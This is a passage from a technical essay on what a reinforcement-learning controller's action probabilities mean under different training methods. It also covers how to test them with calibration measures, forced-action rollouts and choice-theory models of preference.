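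Suppose the step size is 0.5 and each arm starts with probability 0.5. Successive pulls of the worse arm raise its probability to 0.73, 0.84 and 0.91. A single pull of the better arm would undo all of this, because the natural gradient divides the update by the probability of the pulled arm, which is now small for the better arm. But each pull of the worse arm makes a pull of the better arm less likely, and the chance of never trying the better arm is about 24%.

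Chung and colleagues use the term "committal behavior" for a controller's tendency to reinforce whatever it happens to do, good or bad. The resulting near-certainty is little evidence about the alternatives. A controller may give the worse of two arms a probability of 0.999 without ever having tried the other.

The usual reply is that a baseline of −1 is a strange choice. Most programs subtract an estimate of the state's value, which is the policy's average return from that state, so that below-average actions become less likely. Chung and colleagues tested this with three actions whose rewards were 1, 0.7 and 0, starting the best action at a probability of 0.6%. With the true state value as the baseline, all 15 runs moved toward the best action. With the baseline that minimizes noise in the updates, which had seemed the natural choice, some runs settled on the second-best action.

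*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) later proved that the sampled natural gradient reaches the best action with probability 1 when it uses the state value as the baseline and a suitably controlled step size. The baseline works by making updates less aggressive, though the noise in the updates is unbounded with or without it.

This is a good reply, though it relies on the true state value. PPO programs use a neural network's estimate, and an estimate that is far too low would act like Chung and colleagues' low baseline. Chung and colleagues also tried different baselines in a grid of four rooms, where the best goal was in the farthest room and two lesser goals lay on the way. Low baselines made the policy lose entropy sooner and get lower returns. With the lowest baseline, the agent ended up unable to reach any goal in time. High baselines led to better returns,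 but the policy still fell short of the optimum.

The action a controller settles on also depends on the type of gradient used to train it. Mei and colleagues prove that, with positive rewards and no baseline, the sampled natural gradient can settle on any action. The plain gradient is slower when gradients are exact, but when they are sampled, its probability of being far from the best action shrinks to zero. *Small steps no more* (2025) strengthens this result for bandits by showing that the plain gradient reaches the best action with probability 1 at any constant step size, provided no two actions have the same average reward. These results concern the limit of endless training. Chung and colleagues found that plain-gradient runs with a negative baseline could still be stuck near the worse arm when the experiment ended.

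### Entropy collapse

*Examining Policy Entropy of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Personalization Tasks* (Dereventsov, Starnes and Webster, 2022) is an early comparison of training methods. In one experiment, a simple policy gradient agent and a simple Q-learning agent learned to label handwritten digits, with a reward of 1 for a correct label and 0 otherwise. They learned the task in about the same time, but for most of its training the policy gradient agent never chose the labels 2, 7 or 8.

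The update rule explains this. A wrong answer received zero reward, so it caused no update. A correct answer raised the logit of that label and lowered the others. Because pixel values are never negative, it had the same effect on every overlapping image, so labels that succeeded early became more likely across images. Dereventsov and colleagues saw a similar difference between standard algorithms, including PPO, on image labeling, music recommendation and advertising tasks.

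They averaged the probabilities over many situations before computing the entropy, so their result reflects how varied an agent's actions are across situations. It doesn't show that Q-learning gives less extreme probabilities in any one situation. An agent that labels every digit correctly and with certainty has zero entropy on each image but close to the maximum on this measure. Their simple Q-learning agent in fact always took its top action. They also left out entropy bonuses, which engineers often use to keep entropy from falling too low.

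An entropy term doesn't guarantee that a policy will keep its entropy, either. Asad and colleagues traced poor Atari scores to entropy in the critic, and those scores coincided with a collapse in the policy's own entropy. Adjusting α, the weight on the entropy term, more slowly also improved the scores.

Most recent work on entropy collapse concerns language models, which choose each word or word fragment ("token") from a fixed list by softmax. Petrenko and colleagues show that entropy falls when already probable actions have high advantages and rises when improbable actions do. PPO amplifies the fall by reusing each batch of experience for several updates. Rounding log-probabilities to a common 16-bit format also makes it harder for rare actions to gain probability. On average, the rounding overstates how much each probability has grown since the batch was collected, so PPO's limit on increases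 takes effect too early and its limit on decreases too late.

*UloRL* (2025) attributes much of the fall in entropy to repeated training on tokens that were already highly probable in correct answers. Entropy gradually fell under ordinary training, but it rose in all three models tested when the program stopped training on those tokens. This fits the running total above, in which an action that keeps doing well keeps gaining probability long after it has become the most probable one.

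*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) adds that noise in the updates builds up and lowers entropy. Runs with a baseline kept more entropy than runs without one, although both ended with similar training rewards. But the theory doesn't predict individual runs well. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) measured the relation between advantages and log-probabilities that is supposed to drive entropy, and found that it correlated only weakly with the actual changes in entropy. It suggests that the theory assumes a different optimizer from the one used in practice.

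Low entropy doesn't by itself mean that a policy is bad. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), one training method drove entropy close to zero early on, but models of two sizes trained this way still solved 61% and 71% of a set of mathematics problems. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains agents for long research tasks, diagnoses a collapse only when a sustained fall in entropy coincides with a plateau in reward. Someone interpreting a controller can apply the same check if the training logs survive, but can't tell from the final probabilities alone whether the controller found the best action or stopped exploring before finding it.

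### Action values with a softmax added afterwards

Some controllers don't have action probabilities. A Q-learning network outputs an estimated value for each action, and the controller usually takes the action with the highest value. In Dereventsov and colleagues' digit task, each try changed only the chosen label's output, moving it toward the reward received. The outputs are therefore estimates of reward, unlike policy gradient logits.

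An analyst can use a softmax to make these values look like probabilities, but has to choose the temperature. In the invented example from the first section, resetting host 1 is worth −18, doing nothing −20, and the other two actions −23 and −30. At temperature 1, resetting the host gets 0.88 and doing nothing 0.12. At temperature 10, they get 0.37 and 0.30. At 0.1, the reset gets practically 1 and doing nothing about two in a billion. The controller resets the host every time, whichever temperature the analyst chooses.

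Here, ranking actions by probability ranks them by estimated value. The ranking is only as reliable as the estimates, which may be especially poor for actions the controller seldom tried. Multiplying the gap in log-probability between two actions by the temperature gives the difference in their estimated values, so it would be simpler to show the values themselves, in units that an operator may understand.

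These invented probabilities also differ from the controller's actual behavior during training. Many Q-learning programs take the top action most of the time and otherwise pick at random from the whole list. With seven actions and a 5% chance of a random pick, the top action has a probability of 0.957 and each of the others 0.007. These probabilities reflect how often the controller takes each action, but they are the same for the second-best action and the worst.

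### Imitated probabilities

A controller can also learn from recordings of people, with no reward at all. Training raises the probability of the recorded actions. If demonstrators take action a in state s with frequency q(a|s), the program minimizes

−Σ q(a|s) ln π(a|s)

The cross-entropy equals the entropy of q plus the KL divergence of π from q, so it is smallest when π = q. The controller's probabilities then estimate how often the demonstrators took each action. A trained network's estimates may not match the real frequencies, so their calibration needs testing.

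Suppose 60% of a plant's operators always choose A in some situation, the other 40% always choose B, and everyone contributes the same number of recordings. A controller that imitates them perfectly gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4. No operator is undecided, even though these probabilities look like mild indecision. If each operator in the A group had contributed twice as many recordings, A would get 0.75 without any operator's preference having changed.

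The imitator's behavior can also differ from that of every person it copied. Each operator makes the same choice in five such situations, but an imitator that samples independently each time does so in only about 9% of cases. If A and B belong to two incompatible plans, switching between them could be worse than following either. Always taking the top action avoids this, but then the imitator's behavior no longer reflects the 40%. A network that can see earlier actions may do better, since the first choice shows which group it is copying.

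*ENVS* (2026) compares imitation with reinforcement learning in agents that operate a computer through its screen. It derives the same result, that imitation brings the agent's entropy to that of the recorded actions, while policy gradient training tends to narrow the distribution. On 54 situations not used in training, the imitating agent had higher entropy than the model it started from, and the agent trained by reinforcement learning had lower entropy. The imitating agent's distribution was broader because its examples were varied, so the breadth does not indicate greater doubt.

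Skilled operators may choose better actions more often, in which case the order of the action probabilities is some evidence of the actions' relative value. But habit, training manuals and convenience also affect how often operators choose each action. The gap between probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 can't be converted into a difference in return without an assumption about how people's choices depend on value.

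Engineers often train a controller by imitation first and reinforcement learning afterwards. The log-ratio learned from the demonstrators is then the first term of the running total. In the previous section's example, the operators' habits give an initial log-ratio of 2.89 in favor of doing nothing. With w = 0.1 and a constant advantage gap of 0.5 in favor of resetting, it takes about 58 updates for the two actions to become equally likely. The operators influence the controller only through this starting point, so enough further training can outweigh their influence, whereas a KL penalty keeps pulling the controller toward the reference policy throughout training.

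### Reading the order and the gaps by training method

The table assumes that the probabilities come straight from the policy, before any mask or filter.

| Training method | What the order may mean | What the gaps may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Return plus future entropy | Order of soft values, which can put a worse action above a better one | Log-probability gap times α is the difference in soft value, if training has converged |
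| Return, with an entropy bonus for the current state only | Order of ordinary action values under the policy, near the stationary point | Log-probability gap times α is the difference in value, adjusted for any rescaling of advantages |
| Return plus a penalty for leaving a reference policy | A mixture of value and the reference policy's order | Difference in soft value only after subtracting the reference policy's log-probability gap |
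| Return only, natural gradient | Order of accumulated past advantages plus the starting point | Size of past advantage gaps, step size and length of training together |
| Return only, plain gradient or PPO | The top action is often good if the controller explored enough; the order of the rest is weak evidence | No fixed conversion into value |
| Action values with a softmax added afterwards | Order of estimated values | Difference in estimated value divided by the temperature the analyst chose |
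| Imitation | Order of how often demonstrators took each action | Ratio of those frequencies |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning for return | Demonstrators' habits, partly overwritten by later advantages | No fixed conversion without the initial policy and the training history |

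## Testing the probabilities against outcomes

The training method suggests what a controller's probabilities could mean, but only data can confirm it. Calibration tests compare the probabilities with how often some event happens. Forced-action tests compare the ranking of actions by probability with the returns from those actions.

### Naming the event

A probability is calibrated for an event if the event happens as often as the probability indicates. The event should occur in about 80% of the decisions where a calibrated controller gives its chosen action a probability of 80%. The event could be that an expert would take the same action, that the task will succeed, or that no other action is better.

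A policy can be calibrated for one of these and badly wrong about another. The imitator in the previous section gives A a probability of 0.6 because 60% of the plant's operators choose A, so it is perfectly calibrated for what an operator would do. If the plant keeps running 99 times in 100 after either action, 0.6 is much too low as a forecast of success. If B is always better, the probability that A is best should be zero, not 0.6.

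### Measuring and correcting the error

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). An analyst sorts N decisions into bins by their stated probability, or "confidence", and computes

ECE = Σ (n_m/N) |f_m − c_m|

where n_m is the number of decisions in bin m, c_m their average confidence, and f_m the share in which the event happened. Suppose a controller makes 60 decisions at confidence 0.9, of which 48 succeed, and 40 at confidence 0.6, of which 26 succeed. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

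A low ECE doesn't mean the confidence is useful. If 88% of tasks succeed, a program that always reports 0.88 has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is the same for failures and successes. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 or 0), also depends on how well the confidence separates successes from failures. It is 0.106 for this program and 0 for one that predicts every outcome correctly with full confidence.

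Temperature scaling is a simple correction that divides all the logits by a single number, chosen to make the events recorded in held-out data as probable as possible. The corrected probabilities rank the actions in the same order, but one number can't correct a controller that is overconfident in some situations and underconfident in others. If the controller samples its actions, the new temperature would also change its behavior, so the correction should be applied to a separate copy of the probabilities that only the display or alarm uses.

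Platt scaling works on the confidence c instead of the logits. It replaces c with 1/(1 + exp(−(uc + v))) and fits u and v to recorded outcomes, so analysts can use it to estimate the probability of any event they have records of.

### A solar plant with a fallback

Passing clouds make a solar plant's output fluctuate. Grid operators limit how fast the output may change, and a battery makes up the difference. The usual controller follows the sunlight as closely as the limit allows, which puts a lot of energy through the battery and shortens its life. In *Learning to Compensate Photovoltaic Power Fluctuations from Images of the Sky*, Spiess, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018) tried to anticipate the clouds with data from a plant in Italy.

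A network was trained to use sensor readings and photographs of the sky to imitate the computed actions of a controller with perfect knowledge of the coming sunlight. The network has three actions: act like the usual controller, raise output at the maximum rate, or lower it at the maximum rate.

On days outside the training data, Spiess and colleagues grouped the learned controller's decisions by the probability of the top action and counted how often that action matched the perfect-knowledge controller's choice. The learned controller's confidence closely matched its accuracy. Because the perfect-knowledge controller, the "expert" in this test, made choices that were optimal in hindsight, the test covered both what the expert would do and which action would turn out best.

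The system used the network's action only when its probability was above a threshold, and otherwise used the usual controller. At the best threshold, 0.7, it achieved 4.35% of the improvement that perfect knowledge would have brought, or about 1.3% less energy through the battery. With thresholds below 0.6, it did worse than the usual controller alone. A network that received the true future sunlight as input achieved 92% of the possible improvement, so the difficulty was in predicting clouds. The calibrated network's probabilities were good estimates of how often it was right, but its actions were rarely much better than the usual controller's.

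The threshold for departing from the usual controller depends on how much there is to gain or lose, so a calibrated probability alone doesn't determine which action to take. If a correct departure raises the return by 1 unit and a wrong one lowers it by 2, departing raises the expected return only when the probability of being right is above 2/3. The action most likely to turn out best can therefore have a lower expected return than a safer one.

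### Robots that follow written instructions

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Many choose each part of a movement, such as the wrist rotation or gripper position, from a fixed list of values using softmax probabilities. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) tested whether these probabilities predict task success. They averaged the probabilities of the selected values just before the first movement and compared the average with the outcome. The study covered 22 combinations of model and task set, with 500 simulated trials each.

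ECE ranged from 0.046 to 0.381. For the model OpenVLA, it was 0.060 on tasks where the robot succeeded 88% of the time and 0.381 where it succeeded 53% of the time. But a model can succeed often and still be poorly calibrated. NORA, another model, succeeded in 96% of trials on one set and had an ECE of 0.210. Overconfidence could account for at most 0.04 of that, so its confidence was mostly much too low.

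Zollo and Zemel also replaced the confidence in each trial with the average confidence for that model and task set. The Brier scores generally changed little, so confidence before the first movement was a poor guide to which trials would fail.

The calibration of the network's confidence improved until about halfway through the task, when the gap in confidence between successful and failed runs tended to be widest, and then leveled off or got worse. A robot that has knocked over a bottle may have no chance of success, yet the network can still give its next movement a high probability, because the softmax covers only that movement, while the test is whether the whole task succeeds.

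One remedy was to average the confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction, generated by another language model, while the robot still followed the original wording. This reduced OpenVLA's ECE from 0.088 to 0.053 on one task set and from 0.151 to 0.116 on another, but it made almost no difference for a third model, MolmoAct. The other remedy was to fit Platt scaling separately to each part of the movement, because ECE differed by up to a factor of two between parts. This worked better than a single correction for the whole movement and in some cases lowered ECE by almost 20%. All of these trials were in simulation, mostly on tasks similar to the training data.

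### A controller with 729 actions

*Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable* (Paul, 2026) describes a controller that sets up a language model before each task. The controller chooses among 729 combinations of prompt style, amount of planning and checking, and several other settings. Paul trained it by two methods, with two random seeds each and 60 tasks per run. The controller gave its chosen combination an average probability of 0.0014, and the language model succeeded on 64% of tasks under one method and 58% under the other. The expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the average gap between predicted probabilities and success rates, was 0.607.

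This is almost exactly the overall success rate, 0.61, minus 1/729. Because action probabilities must add up to one, a policy that treats all 729 combinations equally must give each one 0.0014, even if each would succeed 61% of the time. Each run was also too short to try more than 60 of the combinations, so the scores had hardly begun to separate. An alarm triggered by low confidence would have gone off on essentially every task.

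Paul suggests temperature scaling, or measuring confidence by the difference in estimated value between the two best combinations, but tested neither. Both would give low confidence even when the two best combinations are equally excellent, because equal logits stay equal at any temperature and the difference in value is zero. A separate model trained to predict success would estimate its probability directly.

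Reinforcement learning can produce the opposite error in language models. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained a model to state the probability that switching off a gene would have a strong effect in cells. The popular algorithm GRPO, which divides each answer's advantage by the spread of rewards among answers to the same question, produced an ECE of 0.29, compared with 0.04 or less for PPO and for GRPO without the division. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that GRPO training on mathematics improved a model's accuracy but worsened its overconfidence, with average confidence rising from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

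### Forcing each action in turn

None of these measurements shows whether a controller ranks its second action above its third for good reason. With a simulator, an analyst can find out by following the definition of an action value:

1. Save the simulator in the state of interest.
2. Force one action for a single step.
3. Let the controller choose every later action, with the same action rule, masks and filters as in service.
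4. Record the return, reload the saved state and repeat many times, then do the same for the other actions.

The average return after each forced action estimates that action's value under this policy. The saved state must include both the controller's memory and the plant's condition. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) note in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* that if a simulator can't save its state midway but is deterministic, replaying all the actions from the start restores that state.

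Testing the KTH defender takes an extra step because the defender can't observe the network's true state. The same input could come from a harmless burst of traffic or from an intruder. If every rollout starts with the intruder present, the test penalizes the defender for not using information that its input didn't contain. To avoid this, rollouts can start from true states collected at simulated moments when the defender had nearly the same input. This is safer than drawing the starting states from the defender's 500 guesses, because any errors in those guesses would carry over into the test.

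The results also depend on what the controller does afterwards. Resetting a host might lead to worse outcomes than waiting only because the defender handles the period after a reset badly. An analyst who suspects this can repeat the test with a better follow-up policy, such as Le and Stadler's comparison agent, which sees the whole network.

### Scoring the order

Kendall's τ is a common measure of rank agreement:

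τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. *Rewarding DINO* (2026), a paper on predicting rewards from images, points out that a τ of 0.5 means 75% of pairs are in the right order. A variant called τ-b allows for ties.

The loss from taking the top-ranked action is a separate measure:

loss = highest Q − Q of the most probable action

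In the invented table from the first section, the defender ranks doing nothing (value −20) above resetting host 1 (value −18). The other five pairs are in the right order, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67, and the loss is 2. If the defender instead put the host reset first and the other three actions in reverse order, τ and the loss would both be 0. The loss shows whether the controller acts well, but anyone who wants to read the whole ranking also needs τ.

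If the controller samples its actions, the relevant loss is the highest Q minus the probability-weighted average Q. For the same table, this loss is 1.8, slightly less than the loss from always taking the most probable action.

*BrandEval* (2026), a benchmark for language models that handle corporate crises, uses forced actions to check a simulator against human preferences. At each of 1,000 decision points, it applies the action a company took and two alternatives, each followed by the same minimal policy. The simulator's ranking agreed with the human-validated ranking at a τ-b of 0.76 and had the same top action 85.4% of the time. Scrambling the link between the text of the actions and the simulator reduced τ-b to 0.04. An analyst could run a similar control on a controller's ranking by shuffling the action labels.

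Noise makes the loss look larger than it is. The action with the highest average in a batch of rollouts often ranks first partly by chance, so subtracting another action's average from its average exaggerates the difference. Choosing the best action from one batch and measuring the loss on a fresh batch avoids this bias.

### How many rollouts

Suppose the return from a given state has a standard deviation σ of 10, and the analyst wants a standard error of 0.25 on the difference between two actions. With N independent rollouts per action, the variance of the difference is 2σ²/N, so

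N = 2 × 10² / 0.25² = 3,200

Pairing the rollouts, so that the attacker's luck and the background traffic are the same after both actions, reduces this number. If the paired returns have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the difference in mean returns is 2σ²(1 − ρ)/N. With ρ = 0.9, 320 rollouts per action are enough. Each source of randomness should have its own stream of random numbers. Otherwise, an extra draw after one action would shift all the later draws and destroy the pairing.

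A standard error of 0.25 gives a 95% margin of about 0.5. The difference of 2 in the table would stand out, but differences below 0.5 would count as ties. Seven actions make 21 pairs, so at that margin about one pair, on average, would appear to differ by chance even if all the actions were equal.

Testing the defender's seven actions would take 22,400 unpaired rollouts per state, or 2,240 paired ones. Le and Stadler simulated 50,000 episodes in each training run, which took about an hour. At that rate, the paired test would take under three minutes per state, or about nine hours for 200 states.

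On the replica of the network, 20 episodes took about 17 hours. Running 22,400 would take more than two years, and pairing them would be hard because real traffic doesn't repeat exactly. The replica is therefore only practical for checking a few large differences. Such checks are worthwhile because the best agent's costs on the replica differed from its costs in the simulator. To keep data collection manageable, the simulator generates packet counts from the attacker's latest action and ignores the rest of the system's condition.

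The spread of returns varies from state to state, so a fixed N runs more rollouts than needed in some states and too few in others. Grushin and colleagues recalculate the error after every rollout and stop once it is small enough and they have run a minimum number. They also cut each rollout short after h steps. If the differences in reward are steady over time, this misses a share γ^h of their discounted total. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, h must be about 460 to keep that share below 1%. The defender's episodes last only 100 steps, so it is simpler to run them to the end.

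### Without a simulator

Many training programs produce a critic that can be run afterwards with very little compute. PPO's critic estimates the value of states, not actions, so using it to compare actions also requires predicting the state each action leads to.

*VinePPO* (2024) found that the critic of a language model trained on mathematics was bad at ranking possible next steps. The model wrote five possible next steps from the same point in a solution, then 256 continuations of each to establish which was best. For most of the training, the critic picked the best step at close to the chance rate of one in five. Yet its explained variance, a standard measure of a critic's quality, was between 0.7 and 0.9. A critic can probably score that well by telling easy problems from hard ones, without being able to compare two steps in the same problem. Averaging the results of fresh continuations,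 nine by default, identified the best step far more reliably than the critic did.

A critic's estimates need checking against rollouts. *TPPO* (2026) does this at fixed points along a model's answer, comparing the change in the critic's estimate with the change in the average result of sampled continuations. It warns that agreement over a stretch of text doesn't show that each small change within it has the right direction. Agreement between a critic and its own policy is also weak evidence, because training used the critic to set the policy's probabilities, so both can contain the same mistake.

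The other option is to estimate returns from logs of past operation. The average return after a logged action depends on what the operators or the older controller did next. An analyst can correct for this by weighting each logged run by how much more or less probable the new policy makes its later actions. The weight is the product of the probability ratios at each step. If the new policy makes each logged action 1.1 times as probable as before, a run of 100 steps has a weight of about 13,800, so a few runs can dominate the average.

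Logs contain no outcomes for actions that nobody took, so a controller that always takes its top action in a given state leaves no evidence about the alternatives there. Human operators do vary their actions, but often for reasons missing from the log. If they reset a host only after a suspicious phone call, resets will appear to lead to trouble because the log omits the call.

*Probabilistic Offline Policy Ranking with Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2023) shows that logs can be used to rank whole policies of differing skill, which is a coarser task than comparing actions. Its method gives each policy a range of plausible scores. In five simulated tasks, the correlation between its ranking and the true one was between 0.90 and 1. The paper also notes that policies with similar average returns are hard to separate using single-number estimates. Two actions in one state usually differ far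 less in return than a good policy and a bad one, because the same controller chooses every later action.

### New seeds and small changes to the input

Retraining the controller with a different random seed shows how much of its ranking of actions depends on the seed. The analyst gives every trained copy the same states and compares how they rank the actions. If the copies earn similar returns but rank two actions differently, the training objective doesn't determine that part of the ranking. This often happens when the actions are nearly equal in value, and then the disagreement is harmless. If rollouts show a large difference in value, at least one copy has ranked the actions incorrectly.

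Agreement across only a few seeds means little. Le and Stadler used four for each method. If training settled on one of two actions by a coin toss, all four runs would agree one time in eight, and seven runs would agree one time in 64. Agreement also doesn't show that the order is right, since an entropy term in the return can reverse the same pair of actions in every run.

A separate test is whether the ranking holds up under small changes to the input that shouldn't matter. Zollo and Zemel, for example, reworded OpenVLA's instructions without changing their meaning. The model's first movement was identical in all six motion components only 43%, 13% and 10% of the time on three task sets. The gripper command matched more than 99% of the time, and the average change in motion was small, between 0.02 and 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. A robot arm can tolerate a small change in direction, but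 when a controller chooses from a short list of actions, a slight change in its logits can make it reset the whole plant instead of waiting.

The change must not alter which action is correct. Adding 10% to every packet count might only add noise, or it might make the counts look like a port scan. For the water plant, an analyst could swap one set of counts from Le and Stadler's 14 days of recordings for another recorded during the same attacker action. The most useful results are the share of swaps that change the top action and the loss from rollouts each time it changes.

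### When a spread of scores marks an important decision

Testing every state is impossible, so analysts use state-importance scores, computed from the network's output, to try to find the states where the choice of action matters. In the video game Pong, for example, the paddle's movement matters little while the ball is far away, but one wrong move loses the point when the ball is close.

*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) proposed two definitions of a critical state, meant to help people judge when to trust a robot. The first counts a state as critical if the policy's entropy is below a threshold, and the second if the highest action value exceeds the average over all actions by more than a threshold. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2025) describes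 a simpler version, the difference between the highest and lowest scores.

The invented table shows how much the definition matters. The best value is −18, the average −22.75 and the worst −30, so the highest-minus-average score is 4.75 and the highest-minus-lowest score is 12, yet the two best actions differ by only 2. Most of the spread comes from resetting everything, which the defender would hardly ever do. A large score can therefore mean that the list contains one terrible option, even if choosing among the realistic options is easy. Including masked actions exaggerates this, so an analyst should leave them out.

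Entropy indicates how important a choice is only if training encouraged the controller to act randomly when the choice doesn't matter. Huang and colleagues included an entropy term in training because training for return alone can make every state look critical. Even with this term, they found the value-based definition more reliable. Their policies sometimes gained entropy by exploiting features of the simulator, such as the clipping of out-of-range actions.

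*Value Alignment Verification* (2020) notes that infinitely many reward functions lead to the same policy, so value gaps can be arbitrarily large. For example, multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best behavior unchanged but makes each gap ten times as large. A gap threshold that works for one controller may therefore be useless for another.

Grushin and colleagues tested importance scores against simulated consequences. They defined the true criticality of a moment as the expected loss of return if the controller takes n random actions and then goes back to its policy. They measured this at 1,000 moments for each of four agents that played Pong or Beamrider, a shooting game. Their importance score, which is quick to compute, was the spread between the highest and lowest log-probabilities or action values.

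The relation was noisy and weak. At many moments with a high score, a few random actions barely affected the outcome. Conversely, some situations where mistakes made the outcome much worse had only middling scores, even for a Pong agent that won nearly every point, so good play doesn't guarantee that the score is reliable.

Grushin and colleagues converted the scores into safety margins: the number of random actions that would, with about 95% confidence, reduce the reward by less than a chosen amount. On held-out data, the underlying limits held at least 93% of the time. In Beamrider, a supervisor who watched only the moments with the top 5% of scores would have been watching just before 47% of one agent's losses and 22% of the other's. This is much better than watching at random, but it misses more than half of each agent's losses.

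Random actions are also an odd comparison for some controllers. One random action in seven would reset the defender's entire system, with a penalty of 12, so many quiet moments would look critical. *Ranking Policy Decisions* (2020) measures importance by substituting a default action, such as repeating the previous one. For the defender, a natural default would be doing nothing, which would show which of its interventions matter.

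Neither substitute reliably finds the moments when the controller is making a serious mistake. If the controller is about to take a disastrous action, a random one may do no worse, in which case the true criticality is low. The quick score depends on the network's estimates, so it will be low wherever those estimates do not reflect a danger. Forced-action tests should therefore include states with high scores, some states chosen at random, and some chosen by engineers who know the plant.

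## Inferring preferences and goals from choice probabilities

Forced-action tests need a simulator, or a plant that someone is willing to experiment on. An outside observer may have only the action probabilities, or a record of behavior long enough to estimate them. Economists have the same problem when they study shoppers. In choice theory, economists and psychologists study what choices from a list reveal about the chooser's preferences. In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers start from a policy and look for a reward that would make that policy optimal.

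### Luce's rule and random utility

The psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959) that the ratio between the probabilities of two options should not depend on what else is on the list. If all the probabilities are positive, this choice axiom means that each option a has a positive value v(a) such that

P(a) = v(a) / Σ_b v(b)

A softmax has this form, with v(a) = exp(z_a/α). In *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) interpret v as a measure of desirability, because an option with a higher v is more likely to be chosen over any given set of alternatives.

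A controller with fixed logits obeys the axiom automatically, because the softmax keeps the ratio between two actions' probabilities the same when other actions are removed. When the water plant's mask removed the host reset, for example, doing nothing stayed 7.4 times as probable as resetting tank 1. This is therefore no evidence of consistent preferences. A more informative test would train a second controller without the reset and compare the ratios. A single list can't test the axiom, since its probabilities can themselves serve as the values v. In *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) note that real datasets typically contain neither every list nor every pair, and they show when such partial data fit Luce's rule.

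In random utility models, choices vary because each option's fixed utility has a random error added to it, and the chooser takes the option with the highest total. If the errors are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the choice probabilities are exactly a softmax of the utilities. Normally distributed errors give similar but not identical probabilities. Some programs sample from a softmax by adding Gumbel noise to the logits and taking the action with the highest total. In those programs, the random utility model describes the actual computation, but the noise comes from a random number generator rather than from any change in what the controller values.

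The assumed error distribution affects the inferred gaps. Suppose a chooser takes one option over a second 62% of the time and over a third 99% of the time. With Gumbel errors, the gap to the third option is about 9 times the gap to the second. With normal errors, it is about 7.5 times.

Debreu (1958), in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility*, found conditions under which the observer doesn't have to pick a distribution. Let p(a,b) be the probability of choosing a over b. The main condition is that whenever p(a,b) ≥ p(c,d), it is also true that p(a,c) ≥ p(b,d). If the options also vary finely enough to produce every intermediate probability, there is a utility scale u for which

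p(a,b) ≥ p(c,d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d)

The scale is cardinal, which means that only its zero point and unit are arbitrary. An observer can therefore meaningfully say that one gap is twice another.

A short list of actions does not vary that finely, but a softmax always meets the main condition, because p(a,b) depends only on z_a − z_b and rises with it. The logits serve as the scale. This cardinal scale measures only how strongly the controller tends toward each action, since gaps between logits need not match differences in return.

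### Frequencies without assumptions about noise

Even inferring which of two options is preferred requires an assumption about the errors. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) show in *Time Will Tell* that if the errors can have any distribution with an average of zero, choice frequencies reveal no preference between any two options. This is because errors can favor the worse option most of the time, as long as the rarer errors in the other direction are large enough to keep the average at zero.

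Their example is a choice between a 1-in-20 chance of winning 20 and a sure payment of 1. The utility of an amount m is m^α. Here α is the person's appetite for risk, which varies uniformly between 0.4 and 1.4 across occasions. The person takes the lottery only when α is above 1, which happens 40% of the time. But the lottery is much better when α is high, so its utility averaged across all occasions is about 0.05 higher than that of the sure payment. An observer who assumed symmetric errors would conclude that the person prefers the sure payment.

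This example is less decisive than it looks, because its result depends on how we put utilities from different occasions on one scale. The formula m^α sets the utility of 1 to 1. If we set the utility of 20 to 1 instead, every choice stays the same, but the sure payment has the higher average utility, 0.096 against 0.05. A controller's return, however, has fixed units, so the average of noisy estimates of it has a clear meaning. If a controller's estimates favor waiting by 1 in 60% of cases and resetting by 4 in the rest, it will usually wait, although the average estimate favors resetting by 1.

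Response times can replace the assumption about noise. People usually decide faster when one option is much better than the other. If a strong but rare preference for y were hiding behind frequent weak choices of x, the choices of y should come quickly. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that x has at least as high an average utility as y if

F_y(t) ≤ (p/(1 − p)) F_x(t) for every time t

Here p is the probability of choosing x, and F_x(t) is the share of x choices that take no longer than t. The condition requires that, for every t, the person chooses x within time t at least as often as y. Suppose someone chooses x 60 times and y 40 times. If 15 of the y choices but only 10 of the x choices take less than a second, the condition fails, and we can't tell from these data which option the person prefers.

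The condition applies whatever the shape of the noise, provided that larger differences in utility produce faster decisions. Data from drift-diffusion models, in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold, satisfy it whenever x is better. If the noise is symmetric, response times can also reveal which of two options a person prefers, even if the person has never compared them directly. For example, if someone chooses z over x slowly but z over y quickly, this suggests that x is closer to z in utility and therefore better than y.

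None of this helps with an ordinary feed-forward network, because it does the same amount of arithmetic for every input. A controller that searches ahead for a variable time might take longer over close decisions, but an analyst would have to confirm that first.

### Randomizing on purpose

The chooser in a random utility model always wants one option at any given moment. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, study a chooser who picks the probabilities themselves, to maximize

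Σ u(a) p(a) − Σ c(p(a))

The penalty c is strictly convex, so the objective favors spreading probability over several options. When c(p) = αp ln p, a controller trained with an entropy term maximizes this same objective in a single decision, and the solution is the softmax.

Fudenberg and colleagues give several reasons why a person might behave like this. Someone unsure of their own utilities may randomize to guard against the worst case. Avoiding mistakes may also take effort, so the person accepts some errors. They also cite experiments in which people seemed to randomize deliberately. An observer who sees only the probabilities can't tell these explanations apart, and softmax probabilities also fit a random utility model with Gumbel errors.

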